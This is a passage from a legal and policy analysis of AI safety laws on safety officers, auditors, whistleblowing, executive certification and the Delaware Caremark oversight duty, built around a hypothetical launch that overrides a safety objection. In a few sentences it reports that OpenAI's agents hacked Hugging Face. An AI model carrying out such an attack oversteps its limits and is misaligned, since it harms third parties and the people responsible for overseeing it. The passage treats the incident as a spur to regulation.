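A lawyer for the state could argue that the act implies the duty, because legislatures don't normally tell an auditor to assess something that need not exist. The framework must also cover internal governance practices that "ensure implementation" of the company's safety processes, and the audit clause refers to personnel responsible for "such implementation". Together, the two clauses suggest that the legislature saw designating senior people as one of those practices.

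The company's lawyer would have a better argument, at least about penalties. The audit clause lists the contents of the auditor's report, and the governance clause requires the company only to describe its approach. The penalty section lists the violations for which the Attorney General can sue, such as skipping the audit or breaking the framework, but doesn't include failing to designate an officer. New York's signed act also shows that a legislature can create the duty to designate one in a single line.

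A developer in Illinois could therefore probably leave the role empty without a penalty, but it would have to publish an audit report that disclosed the gap. Few companies would accept that to avoid an appointment that requires almost nothing of them. Once a company's framework provides for the role, the duty to comply with the framework covers the role too, and leaving it empty could become a violation.

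### What empowerment could mean

A company can designate an officer in an afternoon, but empowering one takes more. The act doesn't define "empowerment". It tells auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, which hardly exist yet for this kind of audit. An undemanding auditor might accept a job description as evidence. A more thorough one would look at past releases and check whether the officer:

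- saw the test results before the launch;
- had enough staff and computing power to question them;
- could delay a release, or only advise against it;
- could take an objection to the board without the chief executive's permission;
- kept their job and bonus after objecting.

In the disputed release, the job description might give the head of safety broad responsibilities, while the launch records would show that the chief executive overruled that person within a week. The auditor could report that the officer had little real power, but this finding alone would not put the company in breach, because the act allows a chief executive to overrule the officer if the framework allows it.

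The finding could still embarrass the company, much as publishing a British minister's written order can embarrass the minister. Because the audit is annual, readers could compare the reports and notice if the officer keeps losing arguments, or if the company replaces the officer after every disputed launch. That depends on how much the company redacts and how specific the auditor is willing to be about a client.

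The named officer also takes on a personal risk, because a chief executive can blame the person responsible for compliance when a release goes wrong, even after overruling them. The officer's best defence is a dated, written objection. None of the three state laws requires the officer to put objections in writing or to sign anything, whereas SB 1047 would have required a signed statement of compliance.

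The designation is probably worth having despite this risk. If nobody is responsible for the framework, nobody has the job of pointing out that a model the chief executive wants to release missed a criterion. An officer with that job has a reason to speak up and can't easily claim later not to have known. But this helps only if the officer is not the chief executive, and neither New York's deleted clause nor the Illinois audit clause requires that.

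### California's rules for auditors

California doesn't require frontier developers to hire an auditor, but it has begun to regulate the people who might do the audits. In September 2026, Newsom signed two bills on independent assessment of AI, CIO Dive reported.

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2029 to set it up. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A registered auditor must give the client a report with a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the act. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Auditors may not retaliate against their employees for whistleblowing. Licensed accountants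 who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the requirements.

Legislators weakened the rules on auditor independence. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the 12 months before it. The final version bars auditors from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job with the client while they are taking part in the audit. They must also refuse the work if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. An auditor could therefore finish a lenient report in June and join the company in July, as long as the two sides didn't discuss the job until the audit was over.

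These rules matter to frontier developers only if their audits are "covered". A California State Assembly analysis of the 2025 draft defines the term narrowly, as an audit of an AI system or model that a state statute requires an independent third party to carry out. On that definition, the rules would not apply to voluntary audits, so the register would do little for frontier safety until California adopted a duty like the one in Illinois.

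The other bill, SB 813, also became law on 9 September (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). It provides for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems and models. The office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, called it a "voluntary flexible framework", so developers can presumably decline an assessment. The state has until 1 January 2028 to certify these organisations, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a press report on McNerney's website.

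The same report gives an example of how hard independence is to achieve. When METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, it used about $400,000 worth of access to an OpenAI model, which OpenAI provided free. That model came from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. An assessor can therefore depend on a developer even without charging it a fee. The Illinois rule on payment would probably allow such help as long as it didn't depend on the findings.

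Neither California act gives an auditor any say over a release. The acts could still affect the Illinois audits, because only a few firms have the necessary expertise and many of them will work in both states. An Illinois auditor has to demonstrate competence, and a California certificate would be an obvious way to do it.

### Staff reports to officers and directors

A safety officer who can't stop a release can still try to reach the board. SB 53 bars retaliation against staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, and it requires a large developer to give them an anonymous reporting process. They can use it if they believe in good faith that the developer has violated the act or that a catastrophic risk poses a substantial danger to the public.

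The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response. Every quarter, it must share reports with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing. Illinois has copied all of this into its own act.

The exception removes a duty to share the report but doesn't forbid sharing it. If a tester reports that the chief executive hid a failed safety test, whoever runs the process may still show the chief executive the report. Either way, the company must share it with the other directors, who have the authority to overrule or dismiss the chief executive. In this respect, the California and Illinois rules go further than Commitment 8 of the Code, which doesn't require companies to pass individual warnings to the board.

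The quarterly schedule is too slow for the disputed release. If the directors received the last batch of reports yesterday, a warning filed today might not reach them for three months, and the launch is a week away. A company can share reports sooner, and a careful general counsel might insist on it, but the law doesn't require faster reporting when a launch is imminent.

Anonymity would not help the head of safety much either, because the chief executive already knows who objects to the launch. The process is more useful to a junior tester who thinks a manager has softened the results before passing them up. Neither statute specifies who should run the process. A company could give the job to its compliance officer, who might answer to the chief executive. That officer would then control how quickly the tester's warning reached the board.

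New York's amended act has no such process and no whistleblower protections of its own, although the state's general whistleblower law still applies. Most of the large developers have their headquarters in California, so the omission matters mainly for employees who work elsewhere.

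## Certification and personal liability

A chief executive who releases a model at 93% against a criterion of 95% may put the company's money at risk, but their own money is fairly safe. Article 101 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission fine "providers" of general-purpose models, and when a company develops the model, the company is the provider. SB 53's penalty section, in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025), applies to "a large frontier developer". New York and Illinois also fine only the developer, and the White House Accord imposes no fines.

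SB 53 is slightly more relevant to a controlling founder than to other executives. AGORA's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines an affiliate as any person who directly or indirectly controls the developer, which could describe a founder with 55% of the votes. But an affiliate's revenue only helps determine whether the developer counts as large, and the developer still pays the penalty.

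Ordinary criminal law still applies to executives. For example, an executive who lies to federal investigators about test results can go to prison. But none of the AI rules adds a personal penalty for an unsafe release or requires an executive to certify that a model is safe.

### Company fines and personal fines

Suppose, as before, that delaying the release would cost the company a net $40 million. Let C be that cost, s the share of the company that the chief executive owns, F the company's fine, f the chief executive's personal fine, and p the probability of both fines. A chief executive who cares only about money releases the model if

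s × C > p × (s × F + f).

Without a personal fine, the chief executive's ownership share, s, cancels out, and the chief executive makes the same calculation as the company. With one, the result depends heavily on that share. If the penalties are certain and the company's fine is $1 million, a founder who owns 10% of the company would delay only for a personal fine above $3.9 million. For a hired chief executive who owns 0.1%, the threshold would be $39,000, though a bonus tied to the launch would raise it.

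Personal fines have the least effect on wealthy founders, who run several of the leading AI companies. A company can also cancel out a fine by paying it for the executive, which is why UK financial regulators forbid firms to do so. But a company can't serve a prison sentence or an industry ban for an executive. The Common Dreams opinion piece *If the AI Executives Are Driving Drunk* argues on similar grounds that criminal liability for executives would be the simplest way to make AI companies careful.

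### California's signed statement

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, came close to making AI executives personally accountable. An early version, in the bill history on LegiPlex, would have required most developers of the largest models to certify each year that they complied with the bill, with the signature of the chief technology officer "or a more senior corporate officer". A later version expressly required the certification to be made under penalty of perjury, and Plural Policy lists a version that combined it with yearly outside audits from 2028.

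The choice of signatory was sensible because the company couldn't leave the signing to a junior compliance lawyer. But the chief executive could leave it to the chief technology officer, who often runs the research that produced the model.

In California, a person commits perjury by wilfully stating as true something material that they know to be false, and the penalty is two to four years in prison. An officer who honestly misjudged a model would not have committed it. Y Combinator, a start-up investor, wrongly warned that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee the misuse of their software, and this warning made the perjury clause a political liability.

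In August 2024 SB 1047's author, Senator Scott Wiener, removed the perjury penalty and changed the legal standard for developers' safety work from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", as the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. False statements to the authorities would lead only to civil penalties, according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), which names Anthropic as the most notable source of the feedback behind the revisions. Nathan Calvin, who then worked for a group that supported the bill, presents the changes in his *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* as a response to concerns from industry, academics and open-source developers.

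The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which the California Legislature passed on 28 and 29 August, still required the same senior officers to sign a yearly statement of compliance. The officer had to assess the harm the model might cause and the risk that the company's safety protocol would be insufficient. The officer also had to describe how they had verified compliance, including which materials they had reviewed. A chief technology officer who had read only a two-page summary would have had to either disclose that to the Attorney General or lie about it.

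The final bill imposed its financial penalties on the developer. According to Pillsbury (2024), a first violation could bring a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and a later violation up to 30%. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum for a first violation would have been $20 million, far more than under SB 53.

The statement wouldn't have stopped the disputed release, because the first statement could be filed up to 30 days after a model went on sale. But in launch week, the chief technology officer would have known that a signature would soon be required and might have asked to see the 93% result in full.

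### Proposals in 2026

Several politicians called for personal liability in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and AI executives warned about their own technology. The Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026) reported that Ro Khanna, a congressman from Silicon Valley, said people who create an AI that does illegal things should face "liability or criminal sanction".

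The federal FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July with four other cosponsors (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026), would allow prison sentences only for violations of an order suspending a model. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could issue such an order if a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Anyone who wilfully violates the order, or wilfully directs someone else to, could go to prison for up to ten years and pay up to $1 million per violation. The order would also bind the developer's affiliates and anyone who knowingly helps to break it, with civil penalties of up to $10 million a day.

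Fines for breaching the act's other duties fall on the developer. Outside assessors would review the largest developers at least every six months, and the lead assessor would have to certify that the report is accurate and omits nothing material. The developer would then have 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems, but no executive would have to sign that description.

In the disputed release, the chief executive would therefore face no personal penalty for overruling the head of safety. If the Secretary then suspended the model and the chief executive told staff to keep it running, the chief executive could go to prison. The threat of prison would be a strong constraint, since a suspension order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, but the government would first have to discover the danger and issue the order.

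The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would cover more of the company's own decisions. It would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, Graham (2026) reported on 1 October in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. A developer would be liable if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack, but failed to build reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. The head of safety's report would be strong evidence that the developer knew, and prosecutors would argue that safeguards below the company's own criterion weren't reasonable.

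Murphy said the bill would force the heads of AI companies to "develop responsibly or face prison time". His description goes further than MeriTalk's, in which the duty falls on the developer. To imprison a chief executive, prosecutors would have to show that the executive personally took part in the offence. Hawley's outline, in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, refers to charging companies.

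Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, proposed on 8 September to apply the state's law on aiding and abetting crime to the developers and deployers of autonomous systems (Forkast, 2026). According to Forkast, liability could extend to owners, controllers, distributors and people who profit from a system, which plainly includes a controlling founder. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 20-year prison term for developing superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. Because this penalty would apply to developing superintelligence at all, a better test result would be no defence.

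Other proposals concern only the company. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, meaning liable even if they had been careful. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill that went back to a Senate committee in May 2026, would instead protect a developer from liability for critical harms it didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Anthropic has circulated a federal draft with safety plans, public reports and outside evaluators, but the summary in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) mentions no certification by an executive.

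The 2026 proposals tend towards punishment after a crime or after an order. None appears to revive the Californian idea of having a senior officer sign a statement about a model.

### Certification in US company law

US law has required executives to certify their companies' accounts since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The chief executives of both companies had claimed not to know about the false figures.

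Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify every annual and quarterly report. They state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material falsehood and the accounts fairly present the company's condition. They also certify that they have set up controls that bring material information to them, have evaluated those controls, and have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses and any fraud involving managers. These duties make it harder for executives to plead ignorance, because they are now responsible for keeping themselves informed.

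Section 906 requires a separate certification of the same reports, with criminal penalties for false ones. An executive who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet the requirements risks up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the false certification is wilful, the maximum rises to 20 years and $5 million.

The first big test was HealthSouth, a hospital company that had invented billions of dollars in earnings. Its chief financial officer, Weston Smith, later testified that he had at first refused to sign the accounts in August 2002. He then signed them, went to the authorities the following March, pleaded guilty and was sentenced to prison. The chief executive, Richard Scrushy, argued that his subordinates had deceived him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him of the accounting charges. The requirement to sign gave Smith a reason to object and probably a reason to confess,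 but it was much less effective against Scrushy.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applied certification to a technology company in 2019, when it settled a privacy case with Facebook, now Meta, for $5 billion. The settlement order requires Mark Zuckerberg to certify every quarter that the company's privacy programme complies with it, and every year that the company complies with the whole order. The company's compliance officers must certify the same things independently. Anyone who certifies falsely faces individual civil and criminal penalties.

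The order therefore imposes a personal duty on Zuckerberg, a founder who can replace his own board. The duty is limited because he may reasonably rely on experts within the company when he certifies compliance. In 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had not fully complied with the order, which Meta disputed, but the agency brought no case against Zuckerberg for a false certification.

### The UK's Senior Managers regime

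UK banking law bases senior managers' personal liability on the responsibilities they hold instead of on what they sign. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards found that senior bankers had escaped blame for the 2008 crisis because so many people had shared each decision. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016 and now covers most UK financial firms.

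A senior manager, including the chief executive, needs a regulator's approval before starting the job. The firm must give the regulator a statement of that person's responsibilities. Larger firms also need a map that shows how managers' responsibilities fit together, so that none is left unassigned.

The duty of responsibility gives these documents their force. A regulator can fine or ban a senior manager if it shows that:

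1. the firm broke a rule;
2. the manager was responsible for the part of the business where this happened;
3. the manager didn't take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop it.

The original legislation would have made managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps. Parliament reversed this in 2016, before the rule took effect, so the regulator now has to prove that they hadn't. Parliament also created a crime of recklessly causing a bank to fail, punishable by up to seven years in prison, but prosecutors have yet to use it.

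If the regime covered frontier developers, the chief executive in the disputed release could not argue that the head of product made the decision to launch. They would have to show that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent a breach, and an unexplained decision to overrule the head of safety would count against them. But the duty applies only if the company broke a rule. If the chief executive had lawfully lowered the criterion to 90% first, there might be no breach to hold anyone responsible for.

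The government now aims to halve the overall burden of the regime. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed reducing the number of senior roles that need approval in advance. It also proposed removing from legislation the separate regime under which firms certify the fitness of less senior staff, so that regulators could replace it with more flexible rules. The regulators proposed giving firms more time to cover unexpected vacancies and requiring fewer updates to statements of responsibilities. The proposals keep the duty of responsibility, which suggests that the regime's critics objected more to the forms and delays than to the principle.

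The regime applies to AI through the banks that use it. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the two regulators, to explain what assurance it expects from senior managers about harm from their firms' AI. A bank executive could therefore be held personally accountable for using a frontier model badly, but the regime does not cover the executive who released the model.

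### Duties of the management body in EU law

EU laws on cybersecurity and online platforms assign duties to the whole management body. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, requires the management bodies of important companies in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing to approve and oversee the company's security measures. Under Article 20, member states must ensure that these bodies can be held liable for the company's breaches of the security rules, and their members must take training. If one of the most critical companies ignores orders to fix a problem, Article 32 also allows its chief executive to be temporarily banned from managing it.

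DORA, the EU regulation on digital resilience in finance, has applied since January 2025. Article 5 gives a financial firm's management body "ultimate responsibility" for managing technology risk, and member states must allow penalties against that body's members, subject to national law.

The Code left out the protection that Article 41 of the Digital Services Act gives heads of compliance. Article 41 imposes no personal penalty on the management body, and when the Commission issues fines under the act, it fines the company.

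| Rule | What the executive or management body must do | What it measures conduct against | Personal consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, sections 302 and 906 | Certify each financial report | Accounting rules and internal controls | Civil action, or up to 20 years in prison |
| Senior Managers regime | Manage a defined area of the business | Reasonable steps to prevent a breach | Fine or ban |
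| FTC order on Facebook | Certify compliance every quarter and every year | The order's privacy programme | Civil and criminal penalties for false certification |
| NIS2, Article 20 | Approve and oversee security measures | The directive's list of measures | Liability under national law |
| DORA, Article 5 | Approve and oversee the management of technology risk | The regulation's detailed requirements | Penalties under national law |
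| Digital Services Act, Article 41 | Oversee compliance and risk management | The act's duties on platforms | None in the act |

Under NIS2 and DORA, a chief executive cannot dismiss security as a technical matter that the board never discussed. But when everyone on a management body approves a measure, each member can blame the others. The UK regime is meant to solve this problem.

### Does signing change anything?

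On 27 June 2002, shortly before Sarbanes-Oxley became law, the US securities regulator created a natural test of certification by ordering the top executives of 947 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent accounts. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) examined the 688 companies with a deadline of 14 August. If investors learned something new from an oath, share prices should have risen when an executive signed and fallen when one failed to sign. The study found no significant reaction to either, in prices or in several other measures of trading.

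Investors may already have known which companies had doubtful accounts, so even an honest oath may have given them no new information. Beverly Hirtle, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied the 42 bank holding companies under the same order and did find share-price gains when their chief executives certified. Banks' assets are hard for outsiders to value, so an oath may be more informative there. AI developers are also hard to judge from outside, but 42 companies in one turbulent summer are weak evidence. Both studies also measure whether investors trusted the accounts more, not whether executives prepared them more carefully.

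The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the UK's other financial regulator, asked about behaviour more directly in its 2020 evaluation of the Senior Managers regime. It surveyed firms and its own supervisors and interviewed senior managers. About 95% of the firms said the regime was having a positive effect on individuals' behaviour. This result is encouraging, but the firms were answering their own regulator, and the evaluation had no comparison group of banks outside the regime.

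Enforcement has been rare. About five years into the regime, the FCA had opened 34 investigations into senior managers and only one had ended in a fine, according to figures the consultancy Bovill obtained from the regulator. That case involved Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, who in 2016 tried to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticising a colleague he had brought into the bank. The FCA and the PRA fined him £642,430 in 2018, and Barclays cut his bonus by £500,000, but he kept his job until 2021. The FCA later banned him from senior roles over a misleading letter about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, and a tribunal upheld the ban in 2025.

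Staley's first case is relevant to AI because he was trying to unmask a whistleblower, but the regulators punished him for his own conduct rather than for a bad decision by the bank. An AI rule would need something closer to holding executives responsible for a company's decisions. The nearest example is the case of Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of TSB, a bank whose botched move to a new computer system locked customers out of their accounts in 2018. The PRA fined him £81,620 in 2023 for not taking reasonable steps to supervise the supplier.

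The small number of cases could also mean that the regime deters misconduct well or that regulators find misconduct hard to prove, and the count alone doesn't show which. But under the earlier formula, a small chance of a fine of this size would hardly influence a founder worth billions.

### Answering for the process or the outcome

Psychologists have tested in the laboratory whether people decide better when they must justify themselves. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed these experiments and found that accountability helps only under particular conditions. People think more carefully if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to an audience that:

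- has views they don't know;
- cares about accuracy;
- is reasonably well informed;
- has a legitimate reason to ask;
- wants to know how they decided, and not only how things turned out.

People who have already committed to a decision tend to look for arguments that support it. In one experiment in the review, Simonson and Staw asked students to keep investing in products after an earlier choice had gone badly. Students who expected to answer for how they made their decision put less money into the losing choice than those who expected to answer for the outcome. Setting a minimum target in advance also reduced how much students put into the losing choice.

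The 95% criterion is a target of this kind, and a chief executive who wants to ignore it has already committed to a launch date. If the duty to justify the release arises only in launch week, the chief executive would therefore use the justification to defend a decision already made. The duty would probably work better if the chief executive knew about it when testing began.

Later evidence makes accountability for outcomes look less harmful. Chang, Tetlock and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Those held accountable for their accuracy forecast better than those held accountable for their method, and the gap grew over time. But forecasters can learn from frequent results, while an AI chief executive may release ten models without a catastrophe and learn very little about the risk of the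 eleventh. A rule for catastrophic risk therefore has to rely mainly on judging the process, which leaves it open to the paper compliance Edelman described. A knowledgeable questioner helps because they are harder to satisfy with a checklist.

### Objections to personal liability

A personal penalty can fall on the wrong person. At HealthSouth, the finance chief went to prison while a jury acquitted the chief executive, and at TSB the PRA fined the head of technology. In the disputed release, the head of safety could be penalized. Supporters of personal liability can reply that statements of responsibilities are meant to prevent this, because the chief executive can't delegate their own responsibility. This reply holds only if the rule requires the chief executive's signature and a record of others' objections. A rule that names only the safety officer would make scapegoating easier.

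Executives might also use paperwork to protect themselves. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, many chief executives require their subordinates to sign internal certifications before they sign the company's. This can alert the chief executive to problems, since a manager who knows of one may refuse to sign, as Smith briefly did. It can also produce hundreds of identical forms that nobody reads. At an AI company, testers might spend launch week drafting disclaimers. Shorter forms with questions about specific results would reduce the problem but not remove it.

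Personal liability could also make recruitment harder. In 2014 two directors of HSBC's UK bank resigned, reportedly over the planned liability rules. Safety jobs at AI companies need rare skills, and a good candidate may refuse one that carries a risk of prison. But a candidate who would be liable for a release also has a strong reason to demand a veto over it before accepting the job, which they could win if the company can't easily find someone more compliant. The objection is weaker for chief executives, whose pay already reflects large risks. Banks have continued to fill their top jobs in the decade since the regime began.

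### What an AI executive could certify

After an independent auditor has checked a company's accounts, its finance chief certifies them against detailed accounting rules. There are no comparable rules for deciding whether an AI model is safe. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), one of the choices California still has to make under SB 53 is how detailed developers' frameworks should be. In September 2026, US senators discussed a federal duty to take reasonable precautions, but Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable" (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026).

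The FRONTIER Act does contain a standard, which its licensed assessors would apply. A developer must reduce risk enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The standard is set outside the company, but it is easier to meet than it sounds. In the earlier example, a delay costing $50 million would avoid $100 million in expected losses from a cyberattack. If the model would bring $2 billion in benefits and the rest of its risk is small, releasing it now meets the standard, even though waiting would be better for the public.

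A chief executive could also sincerely believe almost any estimate of the benefits. Perjury and false certification require the signatory to know that the statement is false. An optimistic chief executive could therefore swear that a dangerous model is safe without committing either offense, so a certificate of safety would mostly reflect the executive's confidence.

Facts are easier to certify. Before the disputed release, a rule could require the chief executive to sign a statement that:

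- the latest safeguard test scored 93%, against a criterion of 95%;
- the company hasn't changed that criterion since testing began, or has changed it on a stated date;
- the head of safety recommended a delay, for reasons set out in an attached note;
- the chief executive has read the note and decided to proceed for stated reasons;
- the chief executive knows of no other material test result that the statement leaves out.

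A court could check every item without deciding how much risk is acceptable. The last item borrows from section 302. If the law attached a penalty like the one in section 906, the signer would be personally criminally liable for hiding a bad result. The chief executive could still sign truthfully and release the model. To constrain that choice, the statement would have to reach someone who could still stop the launch, such as the board or a regulator.

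## The directors' duty of oversight

A board that hears about the 93% result can stop the launch. None of the AI rules obliges it to, but older company law might. The directors of a Delaware company owe it a duty of care, which means informing themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which means acting in good faith for the company's benefit. The Delaware courts have developed a duty of oversight from these two duties. It requires directors to try to learn whether the company is breaking the law or heading for serious harm, and to respond if it is. A director who breaches this duty can personally owe the company damages.

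The business judgment rule protects most decisions that a board actually makes. Courts presume that directors acted in good faith and on adequate information, and they don't substitute their own judgment. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Breach Of Fiduciary Duty Claims* (2026) describes a June ruling by the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, that a shareholder's disagreement with a board doesn't overcome this presumption. If directors weighed the head of safety's objection to releasing a model and lawfully approved the release anyway, a court would normally leave their decision alone, even if the model later did harm.

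### The Caremark test

The leading case concerned Caremark, a healthcare company that paid about $250 million after an investigation into its payments to doctors who referred patients. In 1996 Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement in which its directors paid nothing. He wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a reporting system, but he called a claim that they had failed to do so "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

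The Delaware Supreme Court adopted his approach ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter*, a case about a bank that had failed to report suspicious transactions. A shareholder now has two ways to make a Caremark claim, which Mondaq's *Delaware Court of Chancery Sustains Caremark Claims in Shareholder Derivative Action* sets out:

- **No system.** The directors "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls".
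- **Ignored red flags.** The board had a system but consciously failed to monitor it, typically by ignoring warnings that the company was breaking the law.

Either way, directors are liable only if they knew they weren't doing their job. A director who knew that no safety information reached the board, and left things that way, may have acted in bad faith, while one who should have asked about safety tests but never thought of it was only careless.

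*Stone* also classified a breach of this duty as disloyalty. Many Delaware companies have charters that excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) points out that these clauses don't cover disloyalty. Shareholders can therefore seek damages for failed oversight despite such a clause, but only if they can show bad faith.

Shareholders also face a procedural obstacle, and most Caremark claims fail there. The claim belongs to the company, so the company receives any damages and its board normally decides whether to sue. A shareholder can sue on the company's behalf (a derivative suit) without first asking the board only by showing that at least half of the directors couldn't consider the request impartially, for example because they face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves. The complaint must give specific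 facts, usually drawn from company records the shareholder requested under Section 220 of Delaware's corporate statute. *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit* (Today's General Counsel, 2025) reports that a judge made shareholders rely on those records alone at this stage.

### Ice cream, aircraft and officers

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the test somewhat easier for shareholders to meet when a company's main risk is a danger to life. Blue Bell Creameries sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workforce, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. Managers had received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak, but the shareholder who sued alleged that none had reached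 the board. The board had no food safety committee and no regular process for discussing food safety.

Blue Bell argued that it had complied with food regulations and that managers told the board about operational issues. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains that nominal compliance didn't show that the board itself monitored safety, and that a system in which managers chose what to report wasn't enough for a "mission critical" risk. The court still left directors wide discretion over the design of a monitoring system, but they had to "try", meaning make a good-faith effort, to put one in place.

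Boeing's directors faced a similar claim after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let both kinds of Caremark claim proceed. The board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, and the plaintiffs alleged that it had treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which was paid by their insurers rather than by the directors themselves.

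The McDonald's case extended the duty to officers. In January 2023 the Court of Chancery held that the company's head of human resources could be liable for ignoring signs of sexual harassment. *The Court of Chancery Holds That Corporate Officers, Like Directors* (Micheletti, 2023) describes this as the first such ruling about an officer. An officer must set up information systems within their own area and either deal with red flags or report them upward. Liability still requires bad faith. In March the court dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded to the problem once they learned of it (Goodwin, 2023).

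In the disputed release, this duty falls on the chief executive, whose area of responsibility is the whole company, and on the head of safety, if that person is an officer. But a claim against an officer belongs to the company too, so an impartial board can decline to bring it.

### Do the AI rules sharpen the duty?

Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* applies Caremark to AI systems that change their own code or training with little human review. It argues that SB 53 makes the risk of such systems a compliance matter for the boards of frontier developers. The reasoning extends to an unsafe release:

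1. Catastrophic risk is central to a frontier developer's business, so its board needs a system for monitoring that risk.
2. The AI rules make managing the risk a legal obligation, so directors can't treat it as an ordinary business risk.
3. The rules cause information about the risk to reach directors.
4. Some of that information will amount to a red flag.
5. Directors who knowingly ignore a red flag act in bad faith and can owe damages.

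#### A central risk

No Delaware court had decided a *Caremark* claim about AI risk by May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). *Marchand* involved deaths and a heavily regulated product, and the courts have been slower to hold directors responsible for software. After hackers used SolarWinds' software to break into its customers' networks, the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against the company's directors in 2022 because the complaint didn't show bad faith.

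A frontier developer would struggle to deny that catastrophic risk is central to its business. Its framework is about that risk, and several chief executives have publicly warned of it. *Marchand* seems a closer comparison than *SolarWinds* if the developer's model can help kill people.

In *Marchner v. B. Riley Financial*, the Court of Chancery explained that the duty of oversight concerns a company's own compliance rather than misconduct by third parties, according to *Sidley Discusses Limits to Caremark Claims* (Sultanian, 2026). A criminal who misuses a model to attack a hospital is a third party. But releasing the model with safeguards below the company's own criterion is the company's conduct, so the shareholders' lawyers would build their case on the decision to release it.

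#### A legal obligation

Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* notes that directors have no discretion to disobey clear legal obligations. Delaware law treats a knowing violation as disloyal even when it is profitable, so directors may not choose to break SB 53 and pay its small fines in order to launch early.

But if the company has lowered the criterion to 90%, or promised only safeguards it "judges adequate", a release at 93% doesn't violate SB 53 and is again a matter of business judgement for the directors. An ambiguous framework, like the one OpenAI said it had when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, also makes it easier for directors to say they believed the release was lawful. Stanford Law School accepts that a company's failure to make a report SB 53 requires would be only one factor in a Caremark case and wouldn't prove bad faith.

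#### Information that reaches directors

SB 53's quarterly staff reports and the assurance reports under the Code go to directors or an independent body. Neither has to include the latest test result before a launch, so a board that wants to see that result before the launch must ask for it.

Oxford Law Blogs (2026) expects AI oversight systems to produce fuller records, which may favour shareholders or directors in court depending on how the company used the systems. Minutes showing that directors spent two hours questioning the head of safety would be strong evidence for the directors, whatever they then decided.

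#### Red flags

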